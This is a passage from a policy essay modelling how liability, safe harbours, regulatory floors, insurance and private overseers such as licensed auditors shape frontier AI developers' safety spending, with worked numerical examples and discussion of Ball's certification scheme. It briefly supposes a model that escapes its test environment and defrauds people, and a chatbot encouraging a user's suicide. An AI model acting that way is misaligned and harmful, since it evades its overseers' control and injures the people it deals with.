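A floor requires the developer to spend a minimum amount and does not change λ. The developer then spends the larger of the floor and what it would have spent anyway. Because the developer already spends 5, a floor of 3 changes nothing, while a floor of 7 raises its spending to 7.

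A safe harbour sets the same kind of minimum but cuts λ to zero for any developer that meets it. A developer that takes the certificate spends exactly what it requires, since spending more would save nothing. The developer takes the certificate if doing so costs less than 11, its cost without the certificate. A certificate that requires spending 3 lowers spending from 5 to 3, and one that requires 7 or 10 raises it to that level. If the certificate requires 12, the developer declines it and spends 5.

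Suppose a certificate that requires spending 3 creates a rebuttable presumption of due care, which plaintiffs overcome in 25 of 36 cases. This reduces λ from 0.36 to 0.25, and the developer spends 4. The calculation assumes that plaintiffs are equally likely to overcome the presumption against careful and careless developers. If care makes the presumption harder to overcome, the developer has a further reason to spend.

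| Rule (λ = 0.36 unless stated) | Safety spending | Expected harm | Developer's cost | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability (λ = 1) | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Partial liability | 5 | 16.7 | 11 | 21.7 |
| Floor of 3 | 5 | 16.7 | 11 | 21.7 |
| Floor of 7 | 7 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
| Safe harbour at 3 | 3 | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Safe harbour at 7 | 7 | 12.5 | 7 | 19.5 |
| Safe harbour at 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 19.1 |
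| Safe harbour at 12 (declined) | 5 | 16.7 | 11 | 21.7 |
| Presumption at 3 | 4 | 20 | 9 | 24 |

In this model, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's complaint that a safe harbour acts as a ceiling is true of every safe harbour the developer accepts. But a safe harbour reduces effort only when the certificate requires less than 5. A floor of 7 and a safe harbour at 7 produce the same spending and the same harm, and differ in who pays for the harm. Injured people can expect to recover 4.5 of the 12.5 under the floor and nothing under the safe harbour.

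A safe harbour raises effort when its standard lies between 10√λ − 1 and 20√λ − 1, which here means between 5 and 11. The upper limit depends on how much liability the developer would otherwise face. If λ were only 0.09, the developer would refuse any certificate that required more than 5. A legislature that wants demanding voluntary standards therefore needs a credible threat of lawsuits against developers who stay outside, so supporters of safe harbours have as much reason as their critics to want strong liability law. Weaker protection also lowers the highest standard the developer will accept. Under the presumption, the developer would accept a certificate that required 7 but decline one that required more than about 8.3.

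The table leaves out the developer's own losses from an accident. In the earlier example, those losses kept Larch spending beyond its certificate. With the table's numbers, a developer certified at 3 would go beyond that level only if an accident lost it business worth more than 16% of the harm to other people.

### When the danger grows

Suppose that models become more capable and expected harm quadruples to 400/(1+x), while the rules stay the same. The best spending for society is now 19. A developer under a floor of 7, still paying 36% of the harm, raises its spending to 11, which brings expected harm to 33.3. A developer certified at 7 keeps spending 7, which leaves expected harm at 50.

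But a private overseer that noticed the change could do better than either. Staying outside the safe harbour would now cost the developer 23, so it would accept a certificate that required 19. Whether a safe harbour beats a floor with liability therefore depends on where the standard is set and how quickly someone revises it. The speed of revision depends on the overseer's own incentives, which the model takes as given.

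Critics seldom mention that a safe harbour has an advantage over a floor if the danger shrinks, because an outdated floor stays in force until a legislature or agency changes it. If expected harm falls to 25/(1+x), the best spending is 4, but the floor still forces the developer to spend 7. A voluntary certificate that requires 7 no longer attracts the developer, which leaves the scheme and spends 2. The cost to society is about the same in both cases, 10.1 with the floor and 10.3 with the certificate.

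For frontier AI, a growing danger is the more serious worry. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that shields conditional on meeting a standard could "ossify" safety practice while understanding of AI safety is still immature. A safe harbour would also make the standard harder to revise, because it leaves fewer developers who exceed the standard, and an overseer can study those developers to learn what a better one would look like.

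### When regulation beats liability

In the example, the regulator knew the single developer's risk and could set the floor anywhere. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (published in 1984), considers a regulator that knows less than the companies do. Companies differ in how much harm they could cause. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only how risk varies across the industry and has to set one standard for everyone. Under that standard, low-risk companies spend too much on safety and high-risk companies spend too little. Liability gives each company an incentive that reflects its own risk, but the incentive is too weak because victims may not sue and companies may not be able to pay in full. Regulation alone works better than liability alone if that incentive is weak enough, or if companies are so alike that one standard suits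 nearly all of them.

Combining a regulatory minimum with liability is often better than using either alone. Each company then spends the minimum or the amount that liability would induce, whichever is larger. The best minimum is usually lower than it would be without liability, because liability already leads the riskier companies to spend more than the minimum.

Shavell gives an example in which the harm from an accident is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 across companies. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70, and it affects only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of a suit, the best standard rises to $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns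 to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company spends more than the standard requires.

In this last case, liability is too weak to make any developer exceed the mandatory standard, so removing it for companies that meet the standard does not reduce their effort, though victims lose whatever compensation they would have received. In the earlier example, a developer with λ of 0.04 spends 1 if left alone and 7 under a floor of 7, with or without immunity. Anyone who predicts that immunity will make frontier developers less careful must therefore assume that the threat of lawsuits affects them now.

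Shavell thought American law broadly fitted the model, because most risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, regulatory requirements seem minimal, and complying with them does not generally protect a company from suit. A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

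For frontier AI, the four considerations conflict. Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, which favours liability. Administrative costs also favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must be funded every year. The other two considerations favour regulation. The argument from developers' knowledge is uncertain, however, since Shavell also considers a regulator with information about a risk that companies underestimate. A government body that tested every leading developer's models might learn of a shared danger before any one developer did.

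### Why developers may pay for little of the harm

The size of λ for frontier AI is partly a legal question. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a plaintiff must link the developer's conduct to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to a particular injury. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other companies may also have modified or deployed the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds a problem with foreseeability, because AI agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer might also argue that a user who broke through the model's safeguards was the real cause. The paper would allow that defence only when the attack was sophisticated, so that a developer could not benefit from weak safeguards.

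Insolvency undermines part of the case for liability when danger is growing. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt the company that made it, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident might be. The developer under the floor moved from 7 to 11 because its expected payments quadrupled along with the harm. If accidents instead become four times as severe when the developer has already reached the limit of what it can pay, λ falls from 0.36 to 0.09, its expected payments do not change, and it stays at 7, the same level as the certified developer.

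One remedy is for courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts already have the power to do this, but concedes that estimating a catastrophe that never happened is very difficult. A court would need a good estimate of the risk to set such damages accurately, just as a regulator would need one to write a good standard.

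Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to turn into injury claims, and lawsuits can take years. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that they would probably choose regulation over liability for frontier AI if they had to pick one, but that liability should supplement regulation. They also describe how negligence law can reduce safety. A company may avoid investigating or recording its models' risks because the record could later help a plaintiff. Legislatures could respond by treating such investigations as evidence of care, which the audit clause in the signed SB 813 does only in part.

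Insurance might make up for some of these weaknesses. An insurer covering a developer's accidents would want to know how likely they were, and could charge careful developers less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that this would work for many AI risks, because insurers have tried it with cyberattacks and largely failed. Companies kept most incidents quiet, so insurers lacked data, and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught them unprepared. Insurers assess customers with long questionnaires that miss important technical details, and they set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a customer that improves its security saves little on premiums. Insurers also don't know which safeguards work best, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to be worse for AI. A single failure in a widely used model could also cause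 losses across the economy at once.

A badly priced insurance policy weakens a developer's incentive to take care. If a developer pays the same premium however careful it is, and the insurer covers every claim, the developer saves nothing by preventing one more accident. Its λ is zero, as it would be in a safe harbour, but nobody requires it to meet a standard.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more hopeful account of the same history, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. Both accounts can be right, because insurers can spread a simple precaution that they can check for, even if they can't judge a company's overall security. AI safety has few such precautions so far. Insurers may also withdraw, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that more policies are excluding AI losses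 as those losses grow.

Insurance depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear their costs. If a certificate ended a developer's liability, the insurer would no longer have a reason to care how the developer behaved.

### Uncertain legal standards

So far the developer has paid its share of the harm regardless of fault. If courts instead applied negligence law, and everyone knew they would require spending of 9, the rule would work the same way as a safe harbour at 9. The developer would spend 9 even with λ at 0.36, because the alternative costs 11. But nobody knows what courts will require of an AI developer.

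Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), followed by their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), shows that uncertainty about the legal standard has two opposing effects on how much care a company takes. A careless company might escape liability, which makes care less valuable to it. But every additional precaution also improves the company's chance of avoiding liability altogether, which gives it a reason to take more care than is socially worthwhile. Either effect can be stronger, even if courts get the standard right on average.

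Suppose the developer from before pays for all of the harm if a court finds it careless and nothing otherwise. If courts are equally likely to require 7 or 11, the developer spends 11, because this costs less than spending 7 and running a 50% risk of paying for 12.5 of harm. If courts are equally likely to require 3 or 15, spending 15 to rule out liability is too expensive, so the developer spends about 6 and accepts a 50% risk of liability. The average requirement is 9 in both cases. A safe harbour at 9 would correct both the overspending and the underspending, because the developer could rule out liability by spending 9, which is less than it expects to pay in total in either case.

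This is probably the best economic argument for safe harbours. 

But a clear standard helps only if it is set close to the right level. A certificate set at 3 would give the developer just as much certainty, and the developer would spend 3.

The same reasoning suggests that developers would accept less favourable rules if the rules were clear, as Baker and Raskolnikov argue of sophisticated companies in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. *Probabilistic Compliance* reaches the related conclusion that less uncertainty tends to produce both more compliant behaviour and larger private gains. An overseer could therefore set a stricter standard in exchange for making it clear. But because the overseer needs customers, a developer could instead push for a standard that is both clear and lenient.

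A floor can also correct the effects of uncertainty. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, assume that every victim sues and every company can pay, so that uncertainty about the legal standard is the only problem. They find that companies take too little care when the uncertainty is large and too much when it is small. Under a floor, companies know that no court will accept less than the regulatory minimum, so they always take more care. This helps when they would otherwise take too little care and makes matters worse when they would take too much. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument in a comment on the article.

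Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of large uncertainty, because courts have little science or precedent to go on when a technology is new. Frontier AI looks similar, so their model supports setting a floor. It also implies that the floor should be below the socially best level of care, since liability will lead companies to raise their care from the floor to that level.

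A standard that works well as a floor is too low for a safe harbour, because companies have no incentive to exceed it once meeting it frees them from liability. In Shavell's example, the $70 standard works only because most companies exceed it. A legislature that granted immunity to every company that met the standard would have to raise it to $86.12 just to match the best result from regulation alone.

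### Precautions that no standard lists

The model treats safety as a single amount of spending, which an overseer can observe and require. Much of what might make AI safer is harder to write into a certificate. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the examples of changing a system's basic architecture and investing more in research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (understanding how they work inside). Regulators would have to identify such measures in advance, while developers are better placed to find them. Weil argues that companies have little reason to exceed specific requirements, but that liability gives them a reason to reduce risks that no regulator anticipated.

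Suppose that a research project costs $2 million and would halve the expected harm from accidents. A developer under a floor of 7 expects to pay $4.5 million for accidents, so it would carry out the project to save $2.25 million. A developer certified at 7 pays nothing for accidents, so it would not carry out the project, although doing so would spare other people $6.25 million of harm. Raising the certificate to 8 or 9 would not solve this unless the overseer knew about the project and counted it.

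The argument is sound for strict liability, which Weil favours, but much weaker for the negligence law that mostly applies today. Weil notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask, similarly, whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques. Safety research that nobody else was doing would then help a developer little in court, so a safe harbour would remove little of the incentive to do it. Van der Merwe and colleagues see somewhat more incentive in negligence, because courts also consider industry practice that goes beyond regulation. But that rewards a company for matching its competitors' safety practices, and only indirectly for exceeding them.

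Strict liability would also produce too little safety research. A post from the Institute for Law & AI describes this research as a public good, because one developer pays for a discovery that its competitors can also use. Liability makes a developer count the harm from its own models, but not the harm that its discovery would prevent elsewhere. Public funding could support the missing research under either a floor or a safe harbour.

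### Model makers and the companies that build on them

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how a floor on one company changes what the other does.

In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the downstream company or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the model maker chooses how safe to make the technology, and the downstream company can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

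In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The model maker and the downstream company split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires the downstream company to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below what the product already has. The model maker can now stop investing, because the downstream company has to reach 0.49 by itself, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The downstream company earns 0.0049, just enough to keep it in the market, while the model maker collects half the revenue at no cost and earns 0.245.

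Without the rule, the model maker would have had no such opportunity. If it had invested nothing, the downstream company would still have added only 0.25, and the model maker would have ended up with a much less safe product and much less revenue. When the companies split revenue equally, the model's formulas give the same reversal for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, and near the bottom of that range the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided that each gets a share. A downstream floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety in this way.

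Floors on both companies can make everyone better off. If the regulator requires the model maker to reach 0.5 and the downstream company to reach 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. The companies could not have achieved this through a voluntary agreement, because the downstream company moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25 once the model maker had invested 0.5. Regulation makes the agreement binding, which may explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

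The result qualifies the earlier finding that a floor never lowers effort, which holds when there is only one company to regulate. It has little bearing on SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315, because both regulate model makers directly. In an example with one model maker and three downstream companies, Laufer and colleagues find that a floor on the model maker alone makes all three products slightly safer. The risk that a floor lowers effort is greater for rules aimed only at applications, such as medical tools or companion chatbots.

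Their model also depends on customers paying for safety. If customers paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without regulation, so a weak floor would have no voluntary effort to displace. The model leaves out injured third parties and lawsuits. Laufer accepts, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that policymakers cannot use the model to choose between liability, audits and taxes.

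Holding the model maker liable is an obvious way to stop it from leaving safety to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from Shavell's later work to AI supply chains: when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. By that standard, a safe harbour that protects everyone connected with a certified product is risky. Under the first version of SB 813, a model maker might have left most of the safety work to the company seeking the certificate and still been protected.

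But contracts can offset the liability that the law assigns. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies downstream companies and becomes liable for accidents. The liability directly encourages safety investment, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on how the costs of accidents arise. In one case, the provider raises its fees to cover the liability, and neither investment nor profits change.

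## Proposals and models for private overseers

A certificate can raise developers' effort if the body that issues it sets a demanding standard and keeps revising it. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, proposed that private companies compete to do this work. Their design, which they called a regulatory market, influenced many later plans for private overseers, including the one behind SB 813.

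### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and switch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) says the regulators might have the power to fine their customers, order audits or revoke licences. The government checks whether each regulator is meeting the targets.

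Companies have to buy the service, so the scheme doesn't need legal protection to attract them. A government could adopt it and leave developers fully liable, which would make it a floor with details set by private regulators. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, divides the work similarly, with government setting goals and IVOs writing the technical criteria. But certification is voluntary in Fathom's version, so developers need another reason to take part.

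Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better ways of testing AI, since a private regulator with a cheap and reliable test could charge less than its rivals. But a regulator can also charge less by checking less, and the government can tell the difference only if it can measure results. It could count frauds or data leaks, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's customers together run a risk of 1 in 100. There would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

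The government would therefore have to judge the regulator by its methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped the regulator would provide. Specialists would also struggle to judge those methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

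### Ball's voluntary scheme

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version of the regulatory market that rewards participating developers with legal protection. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety standards. A developer can apply for a certificate from any of these bodies, which then audits the developer once a year.

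While a developer holds the certificate, it is protected from tort claims (private suits over injury or damage) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The private body can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying. The commission audits the private bodies, renews their licences periodically, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's violations.

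Ball's scheme gives developers much less protection than the first version of SB 813, which also covered malfunctions and made an exception only for intentional misconduct. Under Ball's scheme, a developer loses its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also stays liable if a model escapes its test environment and defrauds people, and the scheme does not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Several of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's objections therefore apply to the bill but not to Ball's proposal, which excludes self-driving cars. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the user's family could probably still sue, because the user had not misused the chatbot to harm anybody.

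But misuse includes some of the worst harms a frontier model could cause. If a terrorist used a certified model to make a biological weapon, the victims could sue the developer only if it had been at least grossly negligent. Ball suggests weaker versions that legislators could choose instead. The protection could apply only to incidents below a certain number of deaths or, say, $500 million of damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that. Or the certificate could create a presumption of reasonable care against every claim, though Ball expects some developers would then not bother to join.

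Ball says that competition between the voluntary scheme and ordinary liability would be a kind of market test. However, only developers would choose between the two, so the test would show which system they prefer, and that might be the one that leaves victims worse off.

### The case against leaving it to agencies and juries

Ball thinks government agencies are too slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often fails to fund them properly even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems. A private overseer could raise money from philanthropists and use AI to design its tests and monitor developers. Ball also worries that a single powerful agency would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, from lawyers to teachers.

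The argument about expertise is weaker than the one about speed. Ball concedes in a footnote that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes have hired good people.

Ball objects to relying on the courts because judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever cases happened to come up. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Most cases are settled or dismissed, so courts produce few precedents that a developer could learn from. Only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. He also compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company.

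Unpredictability is a real problem, but Ball's scheme would not keep cases away from juries. A victim's lawyer would claim that the developer had been grossly negligent, and a court would have to decide how careless it had been. The comparison with vaccines also weakens the proposal, because the vaccine programme pays victims and Ball's scheme has no fund to do so. If the person who misused the model had no money, or nobody could find them, the victims would get nothing.

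The telephone comparison fails because a phone company can do little about what people say to each other, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them. Ball lists both safeguards among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. That is a good reason to keep some pressure on developers, though a strict overseer could apply that pressure instead of a court.

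### Revoking an overseer's licence

Developers might choose whichever overseer requires the least of them. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes an overseer's licence, every developer that overseer certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both use the most lenient overseer. A stricter one would cost each an extra $4 million a year in safety work. Each has a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, and losing its legal protection would cost either company $60 million. If only the company that had the accident lost its protection, Alder would expect to lose 5% of $60 million, or $3 million a year. This is less than the $4 million it saves, so it would stay with the lenient overseer.

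Under Ball's rule, Alder also loses its protection if Birch has an accident. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is 9.75%, so Alder's expected loss rises to $5.85 million. Alder is now better off moving to the stricter overseer, assuming the commission would never revoke that overseer's licence.

The rule also gives a certified developer some reason to do more than its certificate requires. If Alder stayed and cut its own accident risk from 5% to 4%, it would save about $570,000 a year, because the overseer would be less likely to lose its licence. The group rule would therefore raise the ceiling on effort a little, even though the certificate would still end most of Alder's liability.

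This assumes that the commission always carries out its threat to revoke an overseer's licence after an accident. If Alder thought the chance of revocation was below about 68%, it would stay with the lenient overseer. The threat becomes more powerful as an overseer takes on more clients. With five clients like Alder, the chance of at least one accident is about 23% a year, and Alder would leave even if the commission revoked licences after only 30% of accidents. But revocation would then strip five developers of their protection at once, even though four of them might have had no accident. The commission would probably be much more reluctant to do this than to revoke the licence of an overseer with two clients.

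The shortage of overseers makes the threat even less believable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialised organisations. Two of the best-known nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, had roughly 21 to 50 staff and 15 to 20 staff respectively. If one of three licensed overseers closed, the other two could not quickly take on all its clients. Under a compulsory scheme such as the FRONTIER Act, those clients could be in breach of the law because they couldn't find an auditor. A government facing that outcome would have a strong incentive to judge the overseer's failure less serious than it was.

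Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument and says the commission will therefore reserve it for serious misconduct. Its bluntness would also keep the commission from using it in many cases where the overseer had simply been too lenient. Fines, closer inspection or a ban on taking new clients would be easier to impose, and a commission with these powers could act before an accident.

Ball does not say whether revocation would apply to past harm. If it applied only to future harm, Birch would keep its defence against the lawsuits that led to the revocation, and both companies could apply to another overseer the next day. The $60 million loss would shrink to the cost of a short gap in protection. If revocation also applied to past harm, the threat would be much stronger, but Alder could face lawsuits over a period when it had done everything its overseer asked.

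### Paying overseers to be vigilant

The government could also pay overseers for doing their job well. Bova and colleagues compare two ways to do this in a model where AI companies race to develop a new product. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster.

Each overseer first decides whether to be careful or lax. Being careful costs 1 unit more. A careful overseer catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. The companies see which kind of overseer they have and then decide whether to work safely. If an overseer catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.

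With a "bounty" incentive, the government pays an overseer only for catching an unsafe company. With a "vigilant" incentive, it always pays the overseer, but takes the money back if the overseer missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows what each kind of overseer earns when the payment is 1.2 units.

| What the AI companies do | Bounty, careful overseer | Bounty, lax overseer | Vigilant, careful overseer | Vigilant, lax overseer |
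|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only if the overseer is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful overseer deters companies from misbehaving and then has no one to catch. A lax overseer earns more in every row, so overseers stop investing and companies keep taking risks. The vigilant incentive pays overseers for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch. Under this incentive, the careful overseer earns 0.2 and the lax one earns nothing in the last row, where companies respond to the quality of oversight.

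This works only if the payment is larger than the extra cost of being careful. The payment has to be larger still if lax overseers sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck, because those overseers then keep some of the money. If they caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

Even the vigilant incentive doesn't eliminate unsafe behaviour. When every company always works safely, lax overseers earn 1.2 and careful ones only 0.2, so overseers become complacent and some companies start taking risks again. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 overseers and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, and find that many, but not all, overseers become careful.

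The vigilant incentive helps most when companies would race unsafely on their own but would be better off if they all worked safely. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, this happens in the model when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, oversight slows companies down for too little benefit. If skipping safety work made companies four times as fast, taking the risk would be the better choice in the basic model even with a 50% chance of disaster.

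That last result sounds absurd because the basic model counts only the losses of the company that causes a disaster. Bova and colleagues also test a version that includes harm to other people, equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner. In that version, private oversight does much more good, and slowing companies down too much becomes a small concern.

This matters for their comparison with a government regulator, which they assume would be just as good at catching unsafe companies but would never stop trying. The regulator ends unsafe behaviour throughout the range where safety is worthwhile, while private overseers only reduce it. The private system still does better under uncertainty, because overseers give up when they can't deter companies and so interfere less where the risks are low. If a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, this advantage matters much less, and the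 government regulator looks more attractive.

The vigilant incentive also depends on the government finding out what overseers missed, which the model assumes always happens. If the government found out only a quarter of the time, the same reasoning would require a payment of more than 4 units, because a lax overseer would usually keep the money. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself, which means private overseers can't fully replace public expertise.

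The models leave out capture, where overseers come to serve the companies they supervise, and they match companies with overseers instead of letting companies choose. They do assume that careful overseers earn less, partly because companies would probably pay more for a favourable evaluation. But if being first to market were worth billions, a developer could offer an overseer far more than the government would.

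Ball's revocation rule resembles a very harsh vigilant incentive, because an overseer keeps its business unless it misses something serious. Bova and colleagues doubt that many companies would enter a market where a single missed problem could ruin them. A penalty strong enough to keep overseers honest could therefore also leave few of them, which would make the penalty harder to use.

### How the designs differ

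Most of these plans let developers choose and pay their own overseers, although their effects on liability differ.

| Design | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who checks the overseer | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The AI company, from a licensed list | The AI company, perhaps with a government incentive | – | Government | None needed |
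| Ball's scheme | The developer | The developer | The overseer; the commission can investigate | A government commission | Ends most claims over users' misuse |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Federal officials | Federal licensing body | None mentioned |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five IVOs | The developer | – | State consumer protection department | Helps in court but is not a full shield |
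| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Open to alternatives | Possibly insurers, a levy or a public fund | Board and executives, sometimes regulators; public summary | A nonprofit whose standards the government approves | Audit can be evidence of care |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses its insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | – | Liability stays |

Even where the law bans fees that depend on the result, as the signed SB 813 does, an auditor still wants repeat business, and an AI evaluator also needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues want developers, auditors and governments to look urgently for other sources of payment, and suggest insurers, businesses that use AI, or a fund run by a regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund assessors. Researchers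 have tested a similar change with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but very little evidence of this kind exists.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, unless auditors also do other work.

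AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay the company that assesses it, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. This is a better incentive than a fee, provided that insurers can judge the risk better than they did with cyberattacks. However, an insurer has little reason to care about damage above the policy limit, just as a developer facing bankruptcy has little reason to care about damage beyond what it can pay.

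Auditors need access to trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities, so publishing their full reports would be unwise. But if only the developer sees the full report, nobody else can tell whether the auditor was thorough. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary. Comparing reports from several auditors would help regulators notice a lenient auditor before an accident.

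Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this problem about a White House AI agreement that relies on independent assessments, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at Enron. It would inspect audits as well as license auditors, so it could catch careless auditors before a disaster. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse automatically when a developer makes an important change to its system. That would have shortened the delay in decertification that weakened the first SB 813.

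The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. An audit that changes nothing mostly wastes money, but if it also blocked lawsuits, it would leave people worse off than having no audit.

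The legal protection a certificate deserves depends partly on how much its auditor could find out. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The upper two, which would include ruling out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. A government that gave developers immunity on the basis of today's audits would therefore be relying largely on the developers' own claims.

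## Experiments on auditors, inspections and minimum rules

Under most plans for private oversight of AI, the developer chooses its auditor and pays it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat began buying pollution audits this way in 1996. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let four economists change the arrangement for about half of the factories in a trial, to test whether auditors become more honest when their clients no longer choose or pay them.

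### How the factories bought their audits

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and wastewater pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The court set rules to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

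In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) show from audit prices alone that these safeguards failed. Factories and auditors told them that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

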